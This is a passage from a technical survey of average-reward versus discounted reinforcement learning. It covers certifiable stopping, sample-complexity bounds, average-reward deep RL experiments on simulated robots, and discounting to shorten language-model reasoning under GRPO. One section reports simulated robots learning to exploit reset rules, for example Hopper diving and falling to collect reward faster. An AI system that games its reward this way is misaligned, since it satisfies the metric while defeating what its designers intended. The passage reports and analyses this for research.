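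The theorem assumes a communicating model, in which no state is permanently out of reach. Otherwise exploration could trap the agent before it had seen the best rewards. The assumption excludes several earlier examples, such as the job that ends for good. The guarantee covers only the policy that HOPE recommends. HOPE keeps acting at random, and at θ = 0 this earns an average of 1.75 per step, compared with 2 under the recommended policy.

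### When an algorithm can stop

A designer would usually like the agent to stop exploring at some point and announce a policy that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Whether this is possible depends on a condition between gain optimality and bias optimality. In a communicating model, a policy is Bellman optimal if its gain g is the same from every state and its own gain and bias satisfy

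g + h(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

for every state s and action a. In other words, no single action looks better than the policy's own choice when the policy's own bias measures the value of the next state. Every bias-optimal policy is Bellman optimal, and every Bellman-optimal policy has the largest gain. At θ = 0, the example separates all three conditions:

| Policy at θ = 0 | Gain | Bias from states 1 and 2 | Bellman optimal | Bias optimal |
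|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in 1 | 2 | 0 and 1 | yes | yes |
| Settle in 2 | 2 | −2 and 0 | yes | no |
| Always stay | 2 | 0 and 0 | no | no |

"Always stay" fails because moving out of state 2 gives a reward of 3 instead of 2 and leads to a state with the same bias. "Settle in 2" passes because its bias in state 1 is −2, the reward lost in returning to state 2, and this loss exceeds the extra reward of 1 for leaving.

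Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm with vanishing error can stop in finite time with a correctness guarantee exactly when the model has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. The guarantee must hold for every communicating model, since the agent does not know which one it faces. The condition is the same whether the goal is a gain-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy. A unique bias-optimal policy is not enough, as the case θ = 0 shows.

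Certifying that a policy has the largest gain is no easier, even though all three policies in the table have it at θ = 0. To certify "settle in 1", the agent must rule out every positive θ, and to certify "settle in 2", it must rule out every negative θ.

The proof generalises this. If an algorithm stops after finitely many observations, a slightly different model would very probably have produced similar observations and the same announcement. The announced policy must therefore be optimal in all sufficiently similar models. Boone and Tuynman show that if a model has several Bellman-optimal policies, at least two of them each have a single set of recurring states. A tiny change to the model can make either of these two the only policy with the largest gain. The change first lowers the reward of every action that the chosen policy does not take. It then adds a small chance of jumping to any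 state and adjusts the rewards to preserve the policy's bias. Every state now recurs, so a worse action in any state lowers the average. The two altered models have no optimal policy in common, so no announcement can be right in both.

For the converse, Boone and Tuynman add a stopping rule to HOPE. The rule maintains a region around the estimated model that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, and stops HOPE when every model in the region has the same unique Bellman-optimal policy. The region's permitted size is proportional to the smallest margin by which the policy's actions beat the alternatives. In the example this margin is |θ| when θ is small, so halving θ roughly quadruples the number of observations required.

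An agent can sometimes stop even when several policies share the largest gain. Suppose state 2 had only two routes to state 1, one with reward 3 and the other with reward 1. Both would lead to the same average, but only the first would be Bellman optimal, and an agent could certify it. But in the earlier example of a counter with room for three customers, limits of 1 and 2 are both Bellman optimal. An agent that had to learn the arrival probability and the rewards could therefore never certify the limit of 2, although it is better.

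### Sample bounds for a nearly optimal gain

The difficulty mostly disappears if the designer accepts any policy whose gain is within ε of the largest. An agent that misjudges the sign of θ loses only |θ| per step, and a large |θ| is easy to detect. Recent work gives finite-sample bounds for finding such a policy, usually assuming a simulator that can generate the next state for any chosen state and action.

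The bounds depend on the bias span H, the difference between the largest and smallest optimal bias across states, which measures how much the starting state matters. If the agent gets a transition probability wrong by x, it can misjudge an action by about xH. Since n samples leave an error of about 1/√n in the probability, this suggests that the agent needs on the order of H²/ε² samples to judge an action to within ε. But rewards between 0 and 1 cannot make the bias swing by H at every step. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, bound the total variance over T steps by about HT, instead of H²T, when T is large.

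Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that the total number of samples required is proportional to

SAH log(SA/δ)/ε²

for S states, A actions and a failure probability of δ, when H is at least 1. This is the best possible dependence if the agent fixes in advance how often to sample each action. Their method solves the estimated model with a discount factor that rises with the amount of data. With 100 state-action pairs, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, it uses γ = 0.990 after 10,000 samples per pair and 0.999 after a million. It doesn't need to exceed the Blackwell discount factor, because it seeks only a nearly optimal gain. The proven constants are too large to be a practical guide, though. In this example, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about six billion samples per pair. Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise them.

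They also analyse the direct method, which computes a bias-optimal policy for the estimated model without discounting. This method picks the wrong policy half the time at θ = 0, but the gain is still nearly optimal. The bound has the same form, with H replaced by the diameter, which is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest route. The diameter is never smaller than the bias span, but the agent does not have to know the diameter.

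Knowing the bias span is a strong requirement. In the θ example, the span is 1 if θ is at most 0 and 2 + θ if θ is positive, so finding the span requires finding the sign of θ. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, give a three-state problem in which the span jumps much more. It is 1/2 if a certain reward R is below 1/2, but can be about 500 if R is just above 1/2 and one transition has probability 0.001. They conclude that no function of S, A, H and the desired accuracy can bound the number of samples needed to estimate the span. Their algorithm instead estimates the diameter to within a factor of 4.

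An agent can nevertheless certify a nearly optimal gain without knowing the span. Take any guess at h and compute, for each state,

max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) } − h(s).

If the guess were exactly right, this number would equal the largest gain in every state. If the numbers for different states differ by at most ε, a policy that attains the maxima has a gain within ε of the largest. In the θ example, the guess h = (0, 1) gives 2 in state 1 and the larger of 2 and 2 + θ in state 2. So once the agent knows that |θ| is at most 0.01, it can prove that a policy's gain is within 0.01 of the largest without knowing the sign of θ.

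Lee, Bravo and Cominetti (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring*, use a version of this test to stop a model-free algorithm. The algorithm stops in finite time with probability 1, but its sample bound grows with H². Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, reduce the dependence to H, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm tries many discount factors, computes upper and lower bounds on the gain for each, and stops when the two bounds for some discount factor are within ε of each other.

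Learning is harder without a simulator, because the agent has to reach each state by its own actions. Tuynman and colleagues show that no bound polynomial in S, A and H is possible in this setting for finding a nearly gain-optimal policy. Zamir and colleagues study an agent that instead tries to limit its total loss while learning. They prove that if the agent doesn't know the span H, the part of the loss that matters most early on must grow with H², whereas an agent that knows H can keep that part proportional to H.

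### Certifying more than the gain

A certificate for the gain doesn't account for one-time rewards, because they don't change the long-run average. At θ = 0, "settle in 2" therefore qualifies as optimal, although it earns less than "settle in 1" at the first step and never more afterwards. The bias criterion, which satisfies both Strong Pareto and anonymity, rules out "settle in 2". HOPE will eventually recommend only "settle in 1", but an agent that follows this recommendation can never certify that it has found the bias-optimal policy.

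Boone and Tuynman suggest looking for nearly optimal policies at the higher orders too, and leave open how many samples exact identification requires when it is possible. To approach bias optimality, Yu and Heidt propose estimating h and the set of tied actions, then solving a second average-reward problem with −h as the reward. They expect nearly bias-optimal policies when both estimates are accurate enough, so their method also needs a rule for which near-ties count as ties.

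In the θ example, a weaker goal would make a certificate possible. Suppose the designer asks for a gain within 0.01 of the largest and a bias at least as large as the bias-optimal policy's. "Settle in 1" meets both conditions for every θ from −0.01 to 0.01. It meets the bias condition even for positive θ, where the bias-optimal policy is "settle in 2", because "settle in 2" has a lower bias from both states. The agent could therefore stop as soon as it knew that θ was in this range, without learning whether θ was 0.

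## Simulated control tasks trained for discounted and for average reward

A simulated walking robot can have a continuous range of postures, so a learning agent can't store a separate value for each one. Instead, it trains a neural network to approximate the values. Changing the criterion from discounted to average reward changes both which policy counts as best and how easily the network learns. Experiments that compare the two criteria often don't separate these effects.

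### Learning from rewards minus their average

An average-reward agent keeps an estimate ĝ of the gain and a value q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This value estimates how much reward above the gain will follow the action. After each step the agent computes the error

δ = r − ĝ + max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. It then moves both estimates by a fraction of the error:

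q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + αδ and ĝ ← ĝ + ηαδ.

Dewanto and colleagues trace the update for q to Anton Schwartz's R-learning of 1993, which *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) calls the basic algorithm for this criterion. The update for ĝ follows a method that Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton published in 2021.

Take the earlier choice between collecting and climbing, with α = 0.5, η = 0.2, all values at 0 and ĝ = 1.

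1. In the low state the agent climbs, gets 0 and arrives in the high state. The error is 0 − 1 + 0 − 0 = −1. The value of climbing falls to −0.5 and ĝ falls to 0.9.
2. In the high state the agent gets 2 and drops back to low, where the best value is still 0, for collecting. The error is 2 − 0.9 + 0 − 0 = 1.1. The value of the high state rises to 0.55 and ĝ rises to 1.01.

Climbing looks bad after the first step only because the agent hasn't yet learned the high state's value. If it keeps trying every action and shrinks α at a suitable rate, ĝ approaches 10/7 and the estimated value of climbing ends up 1/7 higher than that of collecting, as in the optimality equation.

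A discounted agent leaves out ĝ and multiplies the maximum by γ. Leaving out ĝ without discounting would usually let the values grow without limit.

### Discounted value averaged over the states a policy visits

Suppose a policy has a single set of recurring states, and let d(s) be the long-run fraction of time it spends in state s. Its discounted values satisfy

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′).

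Now average both sides over the states, with weights d(s). The left side becomes the average value, V̄. The rewards average to the gain g. If the current state has the long-run frequencies, so does the next state, and the last term averages to γV̄. Hence V̄ = g + γV̄, or

V̄ = g/(1 − γ).

So at any fixed γ, this average ranks policies in the same order as gain. The example at γ = 0.5 shows how much this order can differ from a state-by-state ranking.

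| At γ = 0.5 | Always collect | Always climb |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value from low | 2.25 | 1.67 |
| Discounted value from high | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Long-run share of time in high | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| Average discounted value | 2.67 | 2.86 |
| Gain | 1.33 | 1.43 |

Collecting is better from both states, but climbing has the higher average because it spends more time in the state where both policies have higher values.

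*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 argument by Naik and others that the discounted objective is not a well-defined optimization problem. The objective is well defined when the policy has a separate entry for each state, because some policy is then discount-optimal from every state. A network that can represent only some policies may have to do worse in one state to do better in another. In Boone and Tuynman's two-state problem with θ = 0, suppose the agent can't tell the states apart and must either always stay or always move. Staying earns 2 at every step, while moving earns 0 from state 1 and 3 from state 2. At γ = 0.4, always staying is worth 3.33 from both states, while always moving is worth 1.43 from state 1 and 3.57 from state 2. Neither policy is better from both states, so choosing between them requires deciding how much weight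 to give each state.

A continuing task never ends and has no special starting point, so the natural weights are the long-run frequencies. With those weights the identity applies, and policies rank in order of gain for every discount factor γ. The choice of γ can still affect how well an agent learns.

This conclusion depends on how the states are weighted. If a robot always starts in the same posture, its designers can rank policies by discounted value from that posture, and then γ matters. From the low state, climbing has a higher discounted value than collecting only when γ is above 5/6. When the weights are long-run frequencies, the averaged discounted value ignores one-time rewards, as the gain does. In a multichain problem, those frequencies also depend on the starting state. If discounting represents a real chance that the process ends, an average over an infinite future is the wrong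 objective.

The starting state also matters for the theory of learning. Proofs for discounted methods use the distribution of starting states to guarantee every state a minimum weight, as *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) points out. Under the average-reward criterion, the starting state's influence fades, so a proof has to bound how much the long-run state frequencies shift whenever the policy changes.

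### Experiments that keep the ranking of policies fixed

Adding 100 to every reward in a continuing task raises every policy's gain by 100 and every discounted value by 100/(1 − γ). This doesn't change which policy is best under any of the criteria, so any effect on a trained agent must come from the training.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran this test on 15 tasks in Mujoco, a simulator of jointed robots. They used four standard discounted algorithms, DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, with ten runs of 3 million steps each, and measured the average reward over the last 10,000 steps. The added constant ruined performance for almost every combination of task and algorithm. On Humanoid, where the simulator puts a two-legged robot back on its feet whenever it is about to fall, three of the four algorithms did worse than random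 actions.

The identity helps explain why. A good Humanoid policy earns about 8 per step, so its discounted values average about 800 at γ = 0.99, or about 10,800 with the added constant. The network has to learn this shared average separately for each state, and its errors can hide the much smaller differences that determine the best action. Raising γ to 0.999 has a similar effect because it multiplies the shared average by ten.

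In *Reward Centering* (2024), Naik and colleagues proposed subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward while keeping the discount factor. At a fixed γ, this shifts every policy's values equally, so it too changes only the training. The table gives Wan and colleagues' results for Humanoid as changes in each algorithm's advantage over random actions.

| Change on Humanoid | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
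|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 to all rewards, no centering | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |
| Add 100 to all rewards, centering | −3% | −8% | −3% | −2% |
| Raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999, no centering | −75% | −53% | −68% | −42% |
| Raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999, centering | −3% | −13% | −9% | −7% |
| Raise γ from 0.99 to 1, centering | −3% | −1% | −10% | −9% |

The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective, because with γ = 1 the centered update is an average-reward update. Agents trained for average reward had no clear advantage, even though they were also scored on it. Across the five tasks in which the simulator resets a fallen robot, switching to the average-reward objective changed the scores of DDPG, TD3 and SAC by less than 10% in either direction and lowered PPO's by up to 17%. A likely reason is that γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which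 is probably long enough to learn to walk.

Centering improved the average reward by 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO, averaged over the 15 tasks. Most of SAC's figure comes from one task, Swimmer, which improved by 2,273%. Without Swimmer, SAC's average improvement is 7%. In ten of the tasks, Wan and colleagues picked the best of 15 settings for each centered algorithm but the best of only two for each original, which favours centering.

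Swimmer, in which a snake-like robot has to propel itself forward, seems the task most likely to benefit from the objective. Raising γ to 0.999 without centering improved TD3 and SAC on Swimmer by about 700% and PPO by 68%, but made DDPG much worse. On every other task, at most one algorithm improved. Adamczyk and colleagues likewise found that discounted SAC does badly on Swimmer at γ = 0.99 but can solve it once γ is carefully tuned, with 30 runs for each setting. These results are what we would expect if γ = 0.99 undervalues slow, lasting gains, as it does in the machine upgrade example.

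But much of the difficulty in the continuing version of Swimmer is unrelated to γ. The robot's recorded front angle drifted to about −50 radians, or eight full turns, so the network kept receiving inputs it had not been trained on. When Wan and colleagues recorded the angles within a single turn, without changing the robot or its rewards, performance rose by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC.

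### Average-reward versions of soft actor-critic

In an actor-critic algorithm, one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) chooses actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the actor for keeping its choices somewhat random, which helps it explore. Hisaki and Ono adapted SAC to the average reward in *RVI-SAC* (2024), and Adamczyk and colleagues developed another average-reward version, ASAC.

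ASAC replaces the discount factor with a learned gain. The critic's values can then drift, because adding the same number to all of them still satisfies the critic's equation. ASAC prevents this drift by always subtracting the critic's value at one reference point.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested ASAC on six Mujoco tasks, with 20 runs each, against three earlier average-reward algorithms: ATRPO, APO and ARO-DDPG. ASAC learned fastest and reached the highest scores, while the others made no meaningful progress on some of the harder tasks. These results are good evidence for ASAC's design, and perhaps for the randomness bonus in particular. They provide little evidence about discounting, since none of the four algorithms has a discounted objective.

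ASAC also outperformed the original discounted SAC on the tasks where Adamczyk and colleagues compared them, but the two algorithms differ in more than their objective. ASAC subtracts the gain, which stabilises training in the same way as centering, and it penalises each fall by about ten times the recent average reward. A fairer baseline would be discounted SAC with centering and the same penalty for falling. Until someone runs that comparison, the small differences between γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 in Wan and colleagues' centered algorithms are better evidence of the objective's effect.

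The same caution applies to older comparisons. They came before reward centering, so part of the advantage of average-reward methods may have come from subtracting the gain. Sridhar Mahadevan compared discounted and average-reward learning in 1994, with values stored in tables. In 2021, Zhang and Ross introduced ATRPO and reported that it beat its discounted counterpart, especially on long tasks, and Ma and colleagues reported similar success for APO.

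Even two programs with the same objective can learn differently because of how they compute the error δ. A program can calculate δ from the formula or divide the change in q by α. Rojas and Lee (2026) show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* that the two numbers are identical with a table but usually differ with a network. If q is a weighted sum of features, the second number is the first times the squared length of the feature vector. With a squared length of 4, using the second number would move the estimate of the gain four times as far at each step. In their experiments on a pendulum and the Atari game Breakout, the gap was wider for more complex networks. They report that the choice of calculation can affect how well deep average-reward algorithms perform.

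### When falling over pays

Counting rewards after a fall makes a much larger difference to behaviour. An episodic task counts rewards only until the simulator resets the agent, whereas a continuing task treats the reset as an ordinary transition and counts the rewards after it too.

Wan and colleagues trained SAC on the episodic and continuing versions of Humanoid, then ran both policies in the continuing version for 10,000 steps. The policy trained on the episodic task earned 6.16 per step and needed 1.4 resets on average. The policy trained on the continuing task earned 8.01 per step and needed 163.5 resets. At that frequency, the penalty of 10 per reset averages only 0.16 per step, so a faster gait that needs more resets still earns more reward.

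The average reward may barely distinguish a policy that rarely falls from one that falls often. With a reset cost of 1, SAC learned a Humanoid policy that earned 7.64 per step before reset costs and needed 215 resets. With a reset cost of 100, it learned one that earned 7.61 and needed 2.2. At a reset cost of 1, the average rewards of these two policies would differ by only about 0.01 per step. The average will reflect how much designers care about falls only if the reward function does.

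Hopper, a one-legged robot, is a more extreme case. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) found that an agent can maximise its average reward by diving forward, falling and waiting for the reset, because diving is faster than hopping. The original reward includes a constant amount for every step. In an episodic task this encourages the robot to stay upright, because it stops receiving the constant once it falls. In a continuing task it receives the constant again after the reset, so the constant hardly affects the ranking of policies. With the constant removed and a penalty of 500 added for each fall, SAC did as well in the continuing task as in the episodic one.

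### Training for early reward as well

None of these robot experiments tests whether an agent takes a one-time reward. An extra reward of 8 raises a 10,000-step average by 0.0008, well below the standard error of 0.07 in SAC's score on Humanoid. Scores taken from the last 10,000 steps of a run exclude early rewards. An agent could therefore violate Strong Pareto at every opportunity and still get the highest score.

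Finite runs can't confirm a long-run average either, because any finite sequence of rewards is compatible with any later average. In the earlier machine example, the agent that never upgrades is still ahead after 100 steps.

If early reward matters, the objective must include it. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, trained for the gain first and then for the bias. "Nearly Blackwell optimal" is another name for bias optimal. They start from a two-state example in Puterman's textbook. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 10 and leads to the second state. The other gives a reward of 5 and leads to the second state with probability 1/2, otherwise remaining in the first. The second state gives a reward of −1 per step forever.

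Every policy has a gain of −1. A policy gradient method repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the objective, so if the objective is the gain, a policy that starts by choosing each action half the time never changes. Maximizing the bias moves the policy toward the action that pays 5, because the bias is 11 for the action that pays 10, 11.33 for the even mixture, and 12 for the action that pays 5. Discounting also favours the action that pays 5, but only if γ is above 10/11.

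Dewanto and Gallagher's method switches from maximizing the gain to maximizing the bias once the gain seems to have stopped improving. Maximizing the bias alone could lower the gain again, because a policy with a smaller gain can have a larger bias, as "always collect" does. They prevent this with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the policy approaches the edge of the region the method is allowed to search.

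Estimating the direction of improvement is also harder for the bias. Each trial has to run until the starting state no longer influences where the agent is, because the estimate combines the steps before that point with a sample taken after it. The method assumes a unichain model. Mahadevan proposed a table-based algorithm for the bias in 1996 but noted that it might not converge because it simultaneously estimates quantities from nested equations.

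Later average-reward robot algorithms, such as ARO-DDPG, RVI-SAC and ASAC, optimized only the gain. In October 2026 Yu and Heidt returned to the bias and proved that their algorithms converge, including on multichain problems. These algorithms use tables rather than networks and need to know which states each action can lead to, but not the probabilities or rewards.

Their basic algorithm splits the problem into regions within which the agent can move around freely. It learns the best average reward in each region, and then whether to stay there or leave for a better region. If leaving is better, the agent only has to reach the exit, so it may collect less reward on the way than it could have, but this doesn't affect its long-run average reward.

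Yu and Heidt tested their basic algorithm and two extensions on 100 randomly generated multichain problems. After training, the basic algorithm's policy had the largest possible gain from about 96% of states, more than either extension. But it earned much less before settling into the set of states where it stays. The extension that also targets the bias had the largest possible gain from slightly fewer states, and its early reward was close to that of an exact bias-optimal policy.

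In theory, a discounted agent with γ close to 1 would also find bias-optimal policies, but learning errors, like rounding, can hide small differences in discounted value. Yu and Heidt ran a noisy version of another of Puterman's examples five times. Their second stage, which uses −h as the reward, picked out bias-optimal policies more reliably than discounted values alone did.

Of these experiments, the one on multichain problems comes closest to testing Strong Pareto, because it scores the reward collected before the agent settles. But it doesn't yet compare biases directly, and some of the policies it compares also differ in gain. Yu and Heidt call the results preliminary.

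## Language models trained to reach answers in fewer steps

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, and every extra token takes time and computing power. If two models answer the same share of questions correctly, most users would prefer the one that writes less. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use discounting to train for this preference and justify the approach with Blackwell optimality.

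In this decision process, the state is the question and the text so far, and an action is the next token, which each transition adds to the text. When the model emits an end token, a checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. All other rewards are 0, and a limit of H tokens forces every response to end. The expected total reward is therefore the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly.

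Since every response ends, the totals are finite without discounting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that such problems allow a discount factor of exactly 1. If each response is extended into an infinite stream by adding zeros after its end, every policy has a gain of 0, whether or not it ever answers correctly. Ayoub and colleagues equate accuracy with the average-reward criterion, but in this infinite version accuracy is the bias. The case tests how the criteria break ties between equal totals, not how they rank streams whose rewards never stop.

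### Accuracy first, then length

Suppose a thorough policy succeeds 90% of the time in 100 steps, a hasty one 80% of the time in 10 steps, and a concise one 90% of the time in 50 steps. Their discounted values are 0.9γ^99, 0.8γ^9 and 0.9γ^49.

| Policy | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.998 | γ = 0.999 | Limit at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.333 | 0.738 | 0.815 | 0.9 |
| Hasty | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.8 |
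| Concise | 0.550 | 0.816 | 0.857 | 0.9 |

The thorough policy beats the hasty one only when γ^90 exceeds 8/9, or γ is above about 0.9987. The concise policy beats the hasty one when γ is above about 0.9971, and it beats the thorough one at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. It is therefore the only Blackwell-optimal policy of the three.

The concise and thorough policies have the same total expected reward. Each expected reward stream contains a single 0.9, at time 50 for the concise policy and time 100 for the thorough one, so anonymity makes them equally good. Only the Blackwell order separates them, because it ranks earlier reward higher. Ayoub and colleagues use this departure from anonymity deliberately. The reward is worth the same at either step, but the thorough policy takes 50 more steps, and the reward function doesn't account for the resources they use.

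Their main theorem generalises the example. Let p be a policy's probability of success and L its average length when it succeeds. With ε = 1 − γ, the discounted value is

V_γ = p[1 − ε(L − 1)] + an error of at most ε²(H − 1)(H − 2)/2.

As in the earlier expansion into gain, bias and higher-order terms, each term outweighs the later ones when ε is small enough. A Blackwell-optimal policy must therefore have the greatest p and, among the policies that do, the smallest L. In Veinott's hierarchy, p is the bias and −pL is the second-order bias, so the theorem describes levels n = 0 and n = 1.

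The main text of the paper also states the converse, that every such shortest-path policy is Blackwell optimal, but the proof doesn't establish the converse, which can be false. Suppose there are two equally likely questions and only two available policies. The first policy always answers correctly in 20 steps, and the second answers one question correctly in 10 steps and the other in 30. Both have the greatest accuracy and the smallest average length. Only the second is Blackwell optimal, because its expected discounted return, (γ^9 + γ^29)/2, is larger than the first policy's, γ^19, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

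L also excludes failed attempts, which receive a reward of 0 regardless of length. For example, suppose two policies each succeed 90% of the time. The first uses 50 tokens when right and 1,000 when wrong, an average of 145. The second uses 51 when right and 10 when wrong, an average of 46.9. The first scores higher under discounting at every γ, although its responses are about three times as long on average. The second would score higher under a fixed penalty per token. Ayoub and colleagues treat discounting and a small token penalty as equivalent in this setting, but the two can rank policies differently when some attempts fail.

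Blackwell's existence proof applies to a finite set of policies, but training adjusts token probabilities continuously, so the set of possible policies is infinite. Suppose a setting x between 0 and 1 gives a success probability of 1 − x² and a length of 100 − 50x. The best x is then about 25(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1, so no single setting is optimal for all such γ. Ayoub and colleagues apply the theorem to the deployed model, which always picks its most probable token. There are finitely many such policies, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find the best one.

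### Choosing a discount factor

At a fixed γ below the threshold, a policy that maximises discounted reward sacrifices accuracy to use fewer tokens. Reasoning for k more tokens increases discounted reward only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/γ^k. At γ = 0.99, 100 more tokens would have to multiply that chance by about 2.7, so the hasty policy has the highest discounted reward in the example. The threshold rises with the number of steps. If all three policies took ten times as many, the thorough one would beat the hasty one only when γ was above about 0.99987.

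Ayoub and colleagues adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound on the threshold to an average over questions. But every possible text counts as a state, so the bound is far too close to 1 to help in choosing a discount factor.

A more useful bound applies when the deployed model always picks its most probable token, so that its answer to each question is either right or wrong. With n equally weighted questions, two policies that differ in accuracy differ by at least 1/n. Discounting lowers a policy's value by at most (H − 1)(1 − γ). It therefore cannot rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one if 1 − γ is below 1/[n(H − 1)]. For 1,000 questions and a limit of 2,048 tokens, this threshold is about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

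Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by trial and error, lowering it as far below 1 as they could without reducing accuracy on the training questions.

### Shorter answers to mathematics questions

The training reward for a response with K reasoning tokens was

γ^K × (reward for correctness) + (reward for correct formatting).

Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the correctness reward, based on the number of tokens between the reasoning tags. When they discounted whole responses instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The models sometimes left out tags that the checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

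Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The baseline was the same method with γ = 1. To slow the changes, they penalised each model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. Discounted models generate fewer tokens per response, so where this mattered the researchers adjusted the number of responses per question to equalise the total number of tokens. Discounting therefore saves tokens when the models are used, but not necessarily during training.

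The two smaller models were trained on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The two larger ones, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, were trained on part of the DeepScaleR collection and then evaluated on four other tests. In each pair below, the figure for γ = 1 comes first.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06 → 91.07 | 218 → 170 | −22% |
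| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87 → 81.07 | 125 → 109 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80 → 64.55 | 491 → 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48 → 24.75 | 328 → 258 | −22% |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00 → 61.00 | 1,134 → 716 | −37% |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00 → 19.33 | 1,264 → 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.46 → 29.85 | 554 → 318 | −43% |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.91 → 35.67 | 1,060 → 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.00 → 59.50 | 737 → 582 | −21% |
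| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.00 → 10.67 | 891 → 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 27.21 → 27.43 | 522 → 437 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.13 → 34.76 | 798 → 684 | −14% |

Responses became shorter in all twelve comparisons, and accuracy fell by more than half a point in only one. The GSM8K and MATH results are the most reliable, since they average three training runs with ten evaluations each. The larger gains in accuracy are less certain. Phi-4's improvement on AIME 2025, for example, amounts to 1.6 of 30 problems.

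For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues reported the value of γ that gave the shortest responses while at least matching the baseline's training accuracy. The results therefore show that some discount shortens answers with little or no loss of accuracy, but they do not show that every γ close to 1 does so.

Stronger length penalties reduce accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) cut a 7-billion-parameter model's token use by 65% on GSM8K and 16% on AIME 2024, and accuracy fell by 1.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. *ExpThink* (2026) reports an extreme case in which correct but long-winded answers earned no reward, the same as wrong ones. The model learned to give very short, mostly wrong answers, and its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell to 43.6%. When correct but long-winded answers earned half the usual reward, accuracy was 82.2%.

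### Why a discount of less than one in a million had an effect

Ayoub and colleagues also varied γ for a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K, with 1 − γ no larger than 5 × 10⁻⁷. They found that lowering γ reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy, and they attribute the lost accuracy to overly aggressive discounting.

With a limit of 1,536 tokens, however, the strongest of these discounts removes less than 0.08% of the reward for a correct answer. A policy that maximised the discounted reward would therefore be within 0.08 percentage points of the highest possible accuracy, so any larger drop must come from the training process rather than from the discounted objective.

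The likely cause is that standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces a response. Suppose four responses are all correct and use 100, 200, 300 and 400 reasoning tokens. At 1 − γ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, their rewards range only from 0.99995 to 0.9998, but dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages are almost the same at γ = 0.9999. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, the advantages are about 1 and −1, so a tiny difference in reward due to length can influence training as much as the difference between right and wrong.

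Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, criticise the γ^K reward for this reason and leave the division out of their own method. *APR* (2026) shows that the division also cancels the size of a different length penalty when every answer in a group is correct. Ayoub and colleagues trained with Hugging Face's TRL software library. The *TRL documentation* includes the division in its advantage formula and gives a setting that turns it off. The division was probably on in their training, since discounts below one in a million had a visible effect.

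Within a single group, the division produces something like Blackwell's tie-breaking, because length has its full influence when all the answers are correct and almost none when some are wrong. But the same network answers all the questions, so training it to be brief on easy ones may also shorten its reasoning on hard ones. That would lower accuracy even with γ very close to 1.

Wrong answers don't cause the same problem here, because they all earn a correctness reward of 0 whatever their length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) finds that penalties that also apply to wrong answers can destabilise training. If a group consists of two wrong answers that differ by one token, dividing by the standard deviation can make their advantages as large as those of a right answer and a wrong one.

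### One discount for easy and hard questions

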